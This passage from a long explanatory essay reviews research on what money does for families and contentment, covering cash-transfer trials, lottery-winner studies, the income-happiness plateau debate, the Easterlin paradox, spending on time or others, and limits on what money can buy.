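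Only one of these results, the increase in activities such as reading and playing, remained statistically significant after Magnuson and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. That increase would move a typical mother from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The money had no significant effect on spanking or on how well mothers interacted with their children in a filmed ten-minute play session.

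Mothers who received the larger payment did slightly worse on all 13 measures of hardship, distress and relationships. Two of these differences were statistically significant at particular child ages. When their children were one, these mothers scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on one of two anxiety scales. That difference had disappeared by the time the children were three, but the mothers then rated their romantic relationships 0.17 standard deviations lower.

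*Unconditional cash transfers and romantic relationship outcomes* (2025), a separate analysis of the same trial, found practically no difference in relationship quality after one or two years. The evidence that the money harmed relationships therefore comes mostly from the third year.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial was designed to detect effects of roughly 0.14 to 0.33 standard deviations, depending on the measure, so it can't rule out smaller benefits. Any benefit for hardship is probably small, because the 95% confidence intervals include average improvements of at most about 0.06 standard deviations.

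Because hardship didn't fall, the trial provides little evidence about what would happen to a family if it did. More than half of the mothers who received $333 a month were still below the poverty line, and raising a baby is expensive, so a larger payment might have reduced hardship. Magnuson and colleagues also suggest that mothers may have felt pressure to spend the money on their children, and about a quarter of it did go on things like books, toys, clothes and nappies. Paying the mother may also have caused conflict with her partner. The researchers proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and the surveys couldn't test them directly.

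Most of the results also rely on mothers' reports about themselves. A woman with "4MyBaby" on her debit card may feel she ought to report more reading and playing. The improvement may not have lasted either, since the two groups reported spending similar amounts of time on activities with their children when the children were four.

The pandemic began during the first round of surveys. It affected both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them, but the same payment might have had a larger or smaller effect in an ordinary year.

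Emily Oster, an economist who writes about parenting research, summarises the trial's other results. An early paper found more brain activity in babies whose mothers received the larger payment, which raised hopes for their development. Later papers found no difference in the children's development or health, or in the mothers' health, drug use or experience of partner violence.

The surveys may have missed some of what the money did. CLASP (2025), an American anti-poverty group, quotes the researcher who led the trial's interviews: "The mothers are certainly not saying this money doesn't matter." A mother can welcome an extra $333 even if she is still short of money and still argues with her boyfriend.

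### Cash and the decision to marry

American politicians have long worried that giving money to mothers discourages marriage. Experiments in the 1970s seemed to show that a guaranteed income raised divorce rates, which effectively ended support for the policy. Later work suggested that the effect on divorce had been overstated. Most benefits make the question hard to study because a mother may lose them if she marries, but the payments in Baby's First Years continued whatever she did.

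*Income Support, Marriage, and Family Stability*, by Shah, Gennetian and colleagues, found that the larger payment made mothers 5.2 percentage points more likely to be married a year after the birth, an increase of 24%. The rise came from couples who were already together. Among mothers living with a partner at the birth, the larger payment nearly doubled the chance of marrying the father within a year. The gap then narrowed as more mothers in the other group married. The paper found no increase in separation or single motherhood over three years.

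Some couples may have been waiting until they felt financially secure enough to marry. Couples can marry sooner without getting on better, so this finding is compatible with the slightly lower ratings of relationship quality. The marriages didn't bring in extra income from husbands, since husbands and live-in partners of mothers with the larger payment earned less during the first year, although total household income still rose.

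### Cash and partner violence in poorer countries

The Family Stress Model predicts that cash will reduce violence between partners by easing the strain on them. Cash could also make it easier for a woman to leave, which might persuade her partner to treat her better. But a man who thinks he should be the provider may resent her income, and a violent man may threaten her to get it.

In low- and middle-income countries, cash transfers have on average reduced partner violence against women. Baranov, Cameron and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical Underpinnings and Meta-analysis of the Effects of Cash Transfers*, pooled experiments and other studies designed to isolate the effect of the money. CGIAR, an international research partnership, reports average falls across 14 studies of 4 percentage points in physical or sexual violence, 2 in emotional violence and 4 in controlling behaviour. If 20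 women in every 100 would otherwise have suffered physical or sexual violence, a fall of 4 points would leave 16.

Some programmes have done better than the average. In a randomised trial on Ecuador's northern border, transfers of cash and food reduced physical or sexual violence by 30% (Buller, Hidrobo and colleagues, 2016, *The way to a man's heart is through his stomach*).

Money can also protect a woman by letting her avoid a relationship. In a South African trial, young women who received cash suffered less violence, partly because they entered fewer sexual relationships (Groves, Gebrekristos and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing the durability of a cash transfer on physical intimate partner violence*).

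Cash made things worse for some women, which the average effect doesn't show. Baranov and colleagues report that violence rose in some studies for women with little education whose husbands had even less. In another programme in Ecuador, cash reduced emotional violence against better-educated mothers but seems to have increased it against less educated mothers who had more schooling than their partners. These results fit the idea that some men feel threatened when a partner who is already better educated than they are also gains money.

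The American mothers saw no similar fall in violence, perhaps partly because there was less of it to prevent. Only about 5% of those who answered the question said that a partner had cut, bruised or seriously hurt them, so the payments would have had to end nearly all of this violence to produce a fall of 4 percentage points. Cash in poorer countries has also usually helped families get enough food, whereas the American payments didn't measurably reduce hardship. A programme that leaves a couple just as worried about food is less likely to reduce their quarrels.

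National wealth doesn't fully explain the difference. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of American research on cash programmes and young people's mental health, cites a review of studies mostly from richer countries. Of the 11 studies in that review that measured domestic violence, 4 found significant reductions. The survey also cites evidence linking American tax credits to less partner violence. The mothers in Baby's First Years all had newborns, and the first months with a baby may be an unusually hard time to improve a relationship with $333 a month.

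### Swedish lottery winners

The cash trials tested fairly small payments to poor people. *Fortunate Families* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger sums by following about 77,000 Swedish lottery players, aged 18 to 44, for up to ten years. It compared players with the same chance of winning each prize, so only luck decided who got more. Its results are per million kronor (about $140,000), which is more than five years of a typical Swede's disposable income.

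For unmarried men, winning a million kronor raised the chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, or 30%. The effect seems to come mainly from men with below-average incomes. Men who won also had 0.056 more children over ten years, or about one extra child for every 18 winners. For women, the effects on marriage and children were small and could have been due to chance. The estimates are too imprecise to show that women respond differently from men on these two outcomes.

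The difference was clearer for divorce. When a married woman won, her chance of divorcing within two years rose by 3.7 percentage points, from a base of about 4%. After ten years there was no sign of an increase. Cesarini and colleagues suggest that the money made marriages that were already failing end sooner. The rise appeared only among women with below-average incomes, and the estimate was larger when the researchers left out the biggest prizes. This suggests that a woman needs enough money to live on her own to leave a marriage, and that money beyond that makes little difference.

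These women may have wanted the money so that they could divorce. The records show when a marriage ended but not whether anyone was happier, so counting every divorce as harm caused by the prize would be a mistake.

When a married man won the lottery, his chance of divorce within ten years seemed to fall by 6.4 percentage points. But the estimate shrank to 0.8 points when Cesarini and colleagues included players up to age 64, and they give this result less weight than their other findings.

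Which spouse wins may matter because the winner tends to keep most of the money. Swedish law divides a couple's property equally by default, but the winning spouse kept about two thirds of the prize during the marriage. After Swedish divorces in general, ex-spouses often still had very unequal wealth. A wife's own prize may therefore help her leave in a way that her husband's would not.

Lottery studies in the United States and Taiwan also found that winning makes unmarried people more likely to marry. Cesarini and colleagues combined these studies with their own Swedish results and estimated that $100,000 raises an unmarried person's chance of being married five years later by about 1.2 percentage points. Winning also led to slightly more children on average. The combined Swedish and American results showed no clear effect on whether married people stayed married, although in both countries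 the estimates were less favourable to staying married when the wife won than when the husband did.

Money from a job may affect a family differently from a prize, because a prize doesn't require anyone to work late. Cesarini and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of other changes in income, many caused by job loss. For men, most found that more income led to more marriage, more children and less divorce. For women, many found that it led to less marriage and fewer children. A woman who gets a pay rise has more money to raise a child, but she also loses more pay for each hour she takes off work.

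The lottery also can't show what would happen if everybody became richer. If poor men struggle to marry because they can't afford a home, more money for all of them should help. If potential partners care more about how a man's wealth compares with other men's, winning the lottery raises his rank, but giving every man the same prize would not change anyone's rank.

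## What money does for contentment

Records of marriages and divorces can't show whether money makes people content. Researchers have to ask them, and the answers depend on the question.

Money could improve people's opinion of their lives without making their days more pleasant, because life satisfaction and emotional well-being can differ. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how her life is going, while emotional well-being is how good or bad she feels from moment to moment or day to day. A mother with a two-week-old baby may be tired, sore and tearful and still say that her life has never been better. A man who laughs with his friends every evening may think he has wasted the last ten years.

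### Asking about a life and asking about yesterday

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton compared the two measures using more than 450,000 responses to a telephone survey that the polling company Gallup ran in the United States in 2008 and 2009. To measure life satisfaction, Gallup asked people to imagine a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and say where they stood. To measure emotional well-being, it asked yes-or-no questions about whether they had felt enjoyment, happiness, worry, sadness or stress "during a lot of the day yesterday", and whether they had smiled or laughed a lot.

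*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) compared people whose households had at least $4,000 a month with people whose households had less. The first group had about four times the income of the second. The table shows how some other circumstances compare with having the higher income, after adjustment for one another. The higher income counts as 1, and a minus sign means that people in that situation did worse.

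| Circumstance | Positive feelings yesterday | Step on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 1 | 1 |
| College degree | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Being married | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Weekend | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| Headache | −4.45 | −0.78 |
| Day spent alone | −7.13 | −0.75 |

Weekends were associated with about as much extra good feeling as a fourfold increase in income, but they made almost no difference to where people placed themselves on the ladder. College graduates placed themselves higher on the ladder but reported little extra good feeling. Headaches and solitude may look slightly worse than they should in the middle column, because Gallup asked about them and the feelings for the same day.

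The ladder may also overstate how much money matters to people's view of their lives, because the word "ladder" may make them think about their salaries. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* reports this effect in a study of how people understand the question. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to prefer asking people directly how satisfied they are.

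### Does happiness stop rising at $75,000?

Kahneman and Deaton found no income above which scores on the ladder stopped rising with income. People with incomes above $120,000 a year scored 0.23 of a step higher than those with $90,000 to $120,000, who scored 0.23 of a step higher than those with $60,000 to $90,000.

Daily feelings levelled off at higher incomes. People in the $90,000–120,000 band reported slightly more good feelings and less sadness and worry than those in the band below, but people above $120,000 did no better. Kahneman and Deaton placed the limit at about $75,000, which is just the midpoint of the $60,000–90,000 band. In today's prices it would be well over $100,000.

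In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton suggested that $75,000 a year might be enough for the things that matter most to people's mood, such as leisure, avoiding pain and seeing people they like. They warned that they had compared people with different incomes and had not followed anyone whose income changed. Their results didn't imply that someone on $100,000 would be indifferent to a $50,000 raise.

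Poverty seemed to make other troubles worse. Among people with less than $1,000 a month, 38% of those without a headache reported a lot of sadness and worry, compared with 70% of those with one. Among people with at least $3,000 a month, the figures were 19% and 38%. The difference was 32 percentage points in the poorer group and 19 in the richer one, though in both groups the share was roughly twice as high among people with a headache.

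A decade later, the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth got a different result by asking people how they felt at the time. His phone app contacted 33,391 employed Americans at random moments, usually three times a day, and collected about 1.7 million answers to the question "How do you feel right now?" They could choose any point on a scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". This method, called experience sampling, doesn't require people to remember and sum up a whole day.

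Killingsworth (2021) reported in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* that average happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it. The calculation for the lawyer and the cleaner assumed the same pattern. It implies that the gap in happiness between households on $20,000 and $60,000 is the same as the gap between households on $60,000 and $180,000, because income triples in each case.

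### How yes-or-no answers produced a plateau

Killingsworth suspected that the Gallup questions gave contented people no way to report becoming happier, because someone who has a pleasant day and someone who has a wonderful one both answer yes. In the Gallup data, people with high incomes gave the happiest possible answer to well over 80% of the questions about good feelings. On Killingsworth's scale, only 5.5% of answers were at the top.

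Suppose we could measure happiness exactly on a scale from 0 to 100, and anyone who scores above 50 says yes when asked if she was happy for a lot of yesterday. Here are three people at each of two incomes. The figures are invented, and the differences are larger than in real data.

| | Happiness at $100,000 | Answer | Happiness at $250,000 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least happy | 40 | no | 40 | no |
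| Middle | 65 | yes | 68 | yes |
| Happiest | 80 | yes | 85 | yes |
| Average | 61.7 | two thirds yes | 64.3 | two thirds yes |

Average happiness is higher at $250,000, but the same share of people say yes, so a yes-or-no survey would show a plateau. The answers could change only if the least happy person crossed 50.

Kahneman and Killingsworth tested this explanation together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In the phone data, they looked separately at the less happy and happier people within each income group. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reports that happiness did level off at about $100,000 among the least happy 15% to 20%. For people at the 15th percentile of happiness, happiness rose less than a fifth as steeply with income above $100,000 as below it. At the 30th percentile, it rose about nine tenths as steeply.

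Among the happiest people, the line became steeper above $100,000, although the evidence for this is weaker. The flattening among the least happy people and the steepening among the happiest partly cancelled out, which is why Killingsworth had seen a straight line when he looked only at averages.

The three researchers compare the Gallup questions to a dementia test that nearly all healthy people pass. The test can show how ill a patient is, but it can't tell a bright person from an average one. Similarly, the Gallup questions measured unhappiness fairly well but happiness badly. The plateau Kahneman and Deaton found was real, but it applied only to an unhappy minority.

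Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money stops helping the least happy people at around $100,000 because it can't relieve the miseries that remain at that income, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. Killingsworth put it more strongly to Penn Today, saying "if you're rich and miserable, more money won't help." The data don't quite support this. They show that the least happy people on $300,000 feel about as bad as the least happy people on $150,000, but these are different people, and the study didn't test whether giving the miserable ones a raise would make them happier.

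The sample is also limited, because people chose to use the app and Killingsworth left out anyone unemployed or retired. His participants resembled the general population in their incomes and in how life satisfaction rose with income, which is somewhat reassuring. But *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* describes several analyses of American and German surveys that found no link between income and daily happiness, though some of this research found that richer people were less often sad.

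### How big is the difference?

The dispute was about how happiness rises with income, and the rise is very small. Killingsworth and colleagues put the difference in typical happiness between people on $15,000 and people on $250,000 at about five points out of 100. That range covers about four doublings of income, so each doubling is associated with a little over one point. A 10% raise, from $50,000 to $55,000, would be associated with less than a fifth of a point.

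Income is also a poor predictor of how happy any particular person is. Its correlation with average happiness was 0.09, so differences in income account for less than 1% of the variation in happiness between people. The correlation with life satisfaction was higher, at 0.17. Killingsworth measured both on a simple sliding scale, so the wording of the ladder can't fully explain why life satisfaction follows income more closely.

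People's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for about three quarters of the link between income and daily happiness, and trouble paying bills accounted for over a third, with some overlap between the two. This fits the case for keeping a reserve, since a person who can pay to fix a broken gearbox has more control over her month. But cheerful people may also feel more in control whatever they earn.

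Killingsworth found that happiness rose with income more than four times as steeply among people who said money was important to them as among those who said it wasn't. Thinking money important went with lower happiness among low earners and higher happiness among high earners. He couldn't tell whether people who cared little about money had found good things that cost nothing, or had tried to buy happiness and given up.

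Very rich people report higher life satisfaction than people with middle or low incomes. *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared about 33,000 Americans of all incomes with two groups of rich people from earlier studies, one of 2,129 people and the other of 49. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, one group consisted of millionaires from around the world and the other of people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. People with low incomes averaged just above 4 on a seven-point scale, while the rich averaged close to 6. The gap between the rich and people with middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between middle and low incomes.

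This need not contradict the small differences in daily mood, because the comparison covers an enormous range of wealth and nobody asked the rich groups how they felt from moment to moment. Killingsworth doubts that money alone produced so large a gap. Rich people may differ in health, work and temperament, and those who agree to answer a survey about happiness may be unusually happy.

More wealth seems to make little difference to the happiness of people who are already rich until they have a great deal of it. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, in *The Happiness of Millionaires*, surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires and found that the richer ones were happier only above about $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other, and then only modestly. Millionaires who had earned their money were moderately happier than those who had inherited the same amount. This may be because they enjoy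 having achieved something, or because the traits that helped them earn the money also make them happy.

### Lottery winners up to 22 years later

None of these surveys can show that money caused the happiness. Healthy, confident and sociable people may earn more and would probably be happier anyway. Lotteries avoid this problem because luck decides who wins how much.

For *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (2018), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedes who had played lotteries between 1994 and 2011. They sent the survey in 2016, 5 to 22 years after the draws. The letter didn't mention lotteries, which made people less likely to give the answers expected of a winner. About 69% responded, 3,362 people in all. The researchers had published their analysis plan before seeing any answers.

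They measured satisfaction with life and with personal finances, and asked how happy people were, all things considered. They also asked 12 questions about mental health over the past two weeks. The table gives the effect of each $100,000 won, after tax.

| Measure | Effect in standard deviations | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | yes |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | yes |
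| Happiness | 0.016 | no |
| Mental health | 0.013 | no |

An effect of 0.037 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of life satisfaction to between the 51st and 52nd. That is a small change, but a $100,000 prize spread over 20 years is worth only about $6,000 a year, around 13% of a typical player's household income. By the researchers' conversion, permanently doubling a household's income would raise life satisfaction by about 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to the 60th percentile. The corresponding estimate for happiness is 0.11 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 55th percentile, and is much less certain.

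The rise in life satisfaction showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, the estimate was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000, higher than for the whole group. This makes it very unlikely that winners had got used to the money. It doesn't show that the benefit grew, because earlier and later winners may differ in other ways.

Most of the benefit seems to come from people being happier with their finances. The prizes had no clear effect on satisfaction with health, friends, relatives, home or neighbourhood, and only a marginal one on satisfaction with spare time. Winners generally did not waste the money. Earlier research on the same lotteries found that winners cut their working hours a little, saved a good part of the prize and spent it slowly.

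Lindqvist and colleagues also compared the effect of winning money with the gap in well-being between richer and poorer Swedes. The two were about the same size for life satisfaction, but for happiness and mental health the effect of winning was about a third as large. This suggests that much of the link between income and good feelings comes from something other than the money, such as good health that makes people both cheerful and able to earn.

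The result contradicts the popular belief that lottery winners end up no happier than anyone else. That belief goes back to a 1978 study that compared 22 Illinois winners with 22 other people and found no significant difference in happiness. A study that small could have missed a real benefit. Lindqvist and colleagues calculated that the Illinois winners were happier by 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000 won, almost the same as the estimate from their own study. The calculation is rough because the average Illinois prize was over $1 million, and the last dollar of such a prize probably adds less happiness than the first.

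### Giving money to people who have little

Swedish lottery players had ordinary incomes in a rich country with a generous welfare state, so money might do more for poorer people. McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers*, combined 45 studies of programmes in low- and middle-income countries, covering 116,999 people. After about two years on average, cash had raised subjective well-being, which includes happiness and life satisfaction, by 0.13 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07. The gain in well-being would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

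Programmes that paid more had larger effects, whether McGuire and colleagues measured the payment in absolute terms or relative to what people already had. As with the Swedish prizes, the money improved well-being more than mental health.

These results look much better than those from the American trials. Stress relief in the OpenResearch trial disappeared by the second year, and mothers in Baby's First Years were no less stressed or depressed. But the American trials may be unusually disappointing. Romero et al. (2021) combined studies from rich and poor countries and found that transfers improved psychological well-being by an average of 0.067 standard deviations in rich countries and 0.115 in poorer ones. Part of the gap arose because programmes in poorer countries more often gave unconditional cash or assets such as livestock, which had larger effects.

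In one experiment, two wealthy donors gave away $2 million in gifts of $10,000 to 200 people in seven countries, some rich and some poor. Dwyer and Dunn (2022), in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, compared the recipients with a control group and found that the money made them substantially happier. According to Bendix, in *Small study suggests money can buy happiness*, the control group had 100 people, and recipients had to spend all the money within three months. Both groups reported their happiness each month. The benefits lasted for at least six months and were detectable at household incomes of up to $123,000.

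Recipients would have remembered the recent $10,000 gift, and gratitude may have made their answers more positive. The experiment also ended too soon to show whether the benefit lasted for years, as it did in Sweden. Under the spending rule, nobody should have had any of the gift left by the sixth month, so the benefit at that point must have come from what people bought, the debts they paid off or their memory of the experience.

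Poorer recipients gained more, and Dwyer and Dunn concluded that moving money from rich to poor would raise total happiness, since the millionaires who gave it away probably lost very little. *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, a commentary on the experiment, praises its design but points out a problem with this inference. Nobody knows exactly how people turn feelings into numbers. People may be reluctant to use the top of a scale, so that the same real improvement adds fewer points to a high score. A poor recipient whose score rises from 4 to 5 may therefore not have gained twice as much as a richer one whose score rises from 8 to 8.5. The problem doesn't affect the finding that both groups gained.

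Evidence from Britain also suggests that money helps the poor most. Reed, Nettle and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the relationship between income and both mental and physical health*, followed British adults from 2009 to 2022. People had better mental health when their household income was above their own average for the period, and an extra £100 a month went with a smaller improvement at higher incomes. Because the study compared each person with themselves over time, differences in temperament between people can't explain the result, but an illness could still have lowered both a person's income and their mood.

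### Getting used to money, and comparing it with other people's

A woman who gets a $10,000 raise may be delighted at first and hardly think about it a year later, which psychologists call adaptation. She may also feel worse than she did before the raise if she learns that all her colleagues got $15,000. Adaptation and comparison with others could each make money less satisfying than people expect.

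Kahneman and Deaton use adaptation to explain why income seems to matter so little in surveys. If two people whose incomes differ by $100,000 swapped places, one would be overjoyed and the other miserable. But once people have lived on their incomes for years, the difference in how they feel is much smaller. Adaptation is rarely complete, though, and the Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied after a decade.

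Lottery wins can't isolate the effect of comparison, because they raise a person's wealth and rank together. *Does money buy happiness?* reports that in a trial of cash payments in Zambia, people's sense of how poor they were compared with other households in their community seemed to explain more of the gain in happiness than their consumption did. If so, giving everyone in the village the same payment would remove some of the benefit.

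In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that the United States had become much richer but Americans were no more satisfied on average, even though richer Americans were happier than poorer ones. This became known as the Easterlin paradox.

Comparison could explain it. Suppose a person's satisfaction S depends on her income y and on the average income ȳ of the people around her:

S = a × ln(y) + b × ln(y/ȳ).

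Here a is how much she cares about what her income buys, and b is how much she cares about having more than others. If her income alone doubles, S rises by (a + b) × ln(2). If everyone's income doubles, y/ȳ stays the same and S rises by only a × ln(2). If a were zero, the rich would be happier than the poor, but economic growth would make no one happier.

The formula also gives a way to test whether people care mostly about their rank. Comparing rich and poor people within one country measures a + b, while comparing different countries, or one country at different times, measures only a. If people do care mostly about rank, income should matter much more within a country than between countries.

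The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers ran this kind of test in 2008, using several large international surveys. They found that life satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income at about the same rate between people, between countries and over time, with no income at which it stopped rising. If so, b in the formula above would be small.

Easterlin has not accepted this. In later work on ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018, Easterlin and O'Connor found no significant link between long-run growth and changes in happiness, and argued that the generosity of the welfare state mattered instead. Other researchers have found that growth and life satisfaction move together more closely over short periods than over long ones. That could happen if recessions make people miserable and recoveries cheer them up, while the long-run trend stays flat. Few countries have surveys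 going back far enough to settle the question.

*Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) reviews this debate and adds new evidence about how people feel. Earlier studies using Gallup's international poll had found that people in richer countries rated their lives higher but hardly felt better from day to day. Those studies relied on yes-or-no questions about the previous day, the kind that produced the $75,000 plateau. The 2026 paper instead uses a European survey that gave nearly 178,000 people in 33 countries four possible answers to how often in the past week they had felt happy, sad or depressed, or had enjoyed life.

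On this measure, emotional well-being also rose with national income. A country with twice the income per person of another scored about 0.6 points higher on a ten-point scale of emotional well-being and 0.9 points higher on life satisfaction. When a country's income was 10% above its own average, it scored about 0.09 points higher on emotional well-being and 0.12 points higher on life satisfaction. The same percentage difference in income therefore mattered about as much within countries over time as between them, much as Stevenson and Wolfers had found for life satisfaction.

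The results are correlations. Richer countries also tend to have more social trust, and when the researchers adjusted for trust, the link between national income and well-being weakened. In Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, well-being didn't rise with national income over the period. The survey included the relevant questions in only four years between 2006 and 2023, too few to show whether people get used to being richer.

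On balance, the evidence is against the strong version of the paradox, which says that economic growth does nothing for contentment. People seem to compare themselves with others, but their contentment doesn't seem to depend only on their rank.

### Buying free time

Even if money has modest effects on average, some people may get a lot from it and others very little, depending on what they buy. Psychologists once advised people to spend money on experiences, such as concerts and meals out, rather than on things. Later studies found that this advice didn't help people with low incomes or from lower social classes, who may get more from practical purchases such as a warm coat.

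A lawyer who hires a cleaner is buying time. High earners may need it most. Killingsworth found that people with higher incomes were more likely to say they had too little time for what they were doing, and that this slightly weakened the link between income and happiness.

In 2017, Ashley Whillans and colleagues assigned working adults to spend money either on saving time, for example by taking a taxi or ordering a meal, or on things such as clothes and books. Those who bought time were in a better mood afterwards. The researchers also surveyed people in several countries and found that those who paid others to do tasks they disliked were more satisfied with their lives, even after adjusting for income.

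A larger survey found a weaker link between paying to save time and contentment. Lok and Dunn (2022), in *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, analysed answers from 15,545 Americans who had applied for loans from a finance company. Nearly nine in ten said they were living pay cheque to pay cheque. Those who regularly paid to save time scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of mood and life satisfaction. But the difference was no longer statistically significant within separate income groups, and it was only marginal for men.

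Oddly, the benefit of buying time appeared mainly among people who said they valued money more than time. People who valued time more were about equally happy whether or not they bought any. Perhaps they had already made enough time for themselves, by living near work or turning down overtime, though the survey can't show this.

Paying someone else to do a chore helps only if the time saved goes to something better. A lawyer who hires a cleaner but spends the extra hour answering work emails may not feel any happier.

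### Spending on other people

In 2008, Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave 46 people either $5 or $20 in the morning. They told half to spend it on themselves that day and half to spend it on someone else or give it to charity. Those who spent it on others were happier that evening, and the amount made no difference. The finding became famous, although the experiment was small and the result only just reached statistical significance.

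In *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, Kim, Adams and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier spending experiment, this time with 133 students in California, who each got $10. People who bought something for someone else scored no higher on the original measure of happiness than people who bought something for themselves. When asked more directly how happy they had been immediately after spending the money, those who had spent it on others gave higher answers.

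How much this supports the original finding depends on which question is better. The original measure combined overall happiness that day with ten feelings, including being alert, strong and attentive. Buying a friend a box of cookies might give pleasure without making anyone more alert, and the pleasure may have passed by the evening. But a person asked how she felt just after buying a present may say what she thinks people ought to feel.

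The original researchers ran larger tests in 2020. In the one closest to the first experiment, 730 students could buy a small bag of treats for themselves or for a sick child in hospital. Those who bought for a child were happier, and this time the evidence was strong. The bags had the same contents and the students never met the children, so neither a better purchase nor a grateful friend could explain the result. In two further tests, people only remembered spending money on themselves or on someone else. One showed no clear difference in happiness, and the other, with 5,199 people, showed a small one.

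So giving probably lifts people's mood, but the experiments involve a few dollars and a few hours. Surveys cover longer periods and larger gifts. Among the loan applicants, people who had given to charity in the past month scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on well-being than those who hadn't, about twice the difference for buying time. The gap was widest among people over 55. Lok and Dunn found a gap even among people who thought they would get more enjoyment from spending on themselves. But happiness may also make people more generous, and losing a job is likely to make someone unhappy and stop her giving.

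Who receives the money also seems to matter. Aknin, Sandstrom and colleagues (2011), in *It's the Recipient That Counts*, asked people to recall spending money on either someone close to them or an acquaintance. Those who recalled someone close felt better afterwards than those who recalled an acquaintance, and it made no significant difference whether the close person was a relative or a friend. The neighbour who paid for his brother's flight may have got more pleasure from that $1,800 than from spending it on himself, provided the two were already close.

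## What money cannot buy, and what payment spoils

The budget-set argument covers only things that are for sale, and it takes for granted that buyers get what they pay for. Conversion can fail for four reasons:

- Nobody can supply the thing, as with lost years or a cure that no one has discovered.
- Paying for it turns it into something else, as with friendship, a sincere apology or an earned honour.
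- Buyers can't tell the real thing from an imitation, as with many kinds of expertise.
- Law or morality keeps it off the market, as with votes and, in most countries, organs.

### What nobody can supply

Money can't buy back the past. A father who worked through his daughter's childhood can retire early and see more of her at 20, but he can't buy time with her as a four-year-old.

A rich patient can pay for laboratories and trials, which may speed up the discovery of a cure for her disease. But money can't guarantee a cure by a particular date, and if she has six months to live, it will probably come too late.

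### What payment turns into something else

In *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning* (2013), the political philosopher Michael Sandel compares buying a friend with buying a kidney. A hired friend isn't a real one, because the money "dissolves the good I seek to acquire", but a bought kidney works as well as a donated one if it is a good match. People may have reasons to forbid kidney sales, but they can't argue that payment ruins the kidney.

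Money seems unable to buy friendship because a friendship consists partly of the friends' reasons for spending time together. If a woman learns that her companion comes only for the $40 an hour, she learns that the companion was never her friend. Similarly, a man who apologises only because someone paid him may not regret what he did. A sailor who buys last year's trophy from the winner still hasn't won the race.

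Payment doesn't rule out affection. A nanny may come to love the child she looks after, but the parents pay her for her hours, and they would have no complaint if she did the job well and felt nothing.

Cash gifts are a less clear case. The economist Joel Waldfogel calculated how much value people lose by giving presents instead of the same amount in cash, and blamed the custom on a stigma against giving money. Sandel replies that the stigma may be worth keeping between people who are close, because it encourages them to be thoughtful. The recipient of a $50 note can buy whatever she likes best, but the note doesn't show that the giver thought about what she would like.

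### What the buyer can't judge

Payment doesn't make a doctor's skill any worse, but the patient has to know which doctors are skilled. In *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020), a LessWrong post, John Wentworth argues that someone who can't tell an expert from a pretender can't reliably buy expertise. If outsiders find it hard to judge performance in a field, many people will claim to be experts, and some will sincerely believe they are. Offering more money doesn't solve the problem, since pretenders can charge high fees too. Wentworth says this is why a software start-up whose founders can't program will usually produce bad software.

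Wentworth's main example comes from 1774, when smallpox reached Dorset, England. Benjamin Jesty, a dairy farmer there, knew that people who had caught cowpox, a mild disease, didn't get smallpox, so he scratched the arms of his wife and two children and rubbed in pus from an infected cow. None of them caught smallpox. That May, Louis XV of France died of it, although he had some of the most respected doctors in Europe. Wentworth argues that a reward wouldn't have saved the king, because he couldn't have told Jesty from the quacks and faith healers. His own doctors would probably have warned him against the farmer.

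Louis XV's death from smallpox is poor evidence that he couldn't have bought protection, because he never tried to. He was widely thought to be immune, since he had apparently had smallpox as a young man. Before vaccination, doctors had a riskier way to prevent the disease, which was to infect people deliberately with material from a patient's sores. In 1768 Catherine the Great brought the English doctor Thomas Dimsdale to Russia to do this for her, and paid him £10,000.

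In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth thinks there is probably some way for Jeff Bezos to cure cancer in five years with a billion dollars, but that Bezos couldn't distinguish anyone who knew how from thousands of people who were wrong. Wentworth is guessing that a way exists. If nobody knows how to do it, Bezos has no one to pay for the cure, and better judgement wouldn't help him.

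### Guarantees, reputations and payment by result

Buyers who can't assess a worker's skill can sometimes still get good work by paying for a guarantee. If the dictionary-maker needs a new roof, for example, a good roofer's work might have a 5% chance of leaking within ten years and a bad roofer's a 60% chance, with a leak costing $8,000 to fix. A ten-year guarantee would then cost the good roofer $400 on average and the bad one $4,800. If the good roofer charges $1,000 extra for the guarantee, the bad one would lose money by matching the offer. She can choose well without knowing anything about roofs, as long as the firm still exists if the roof leaks.

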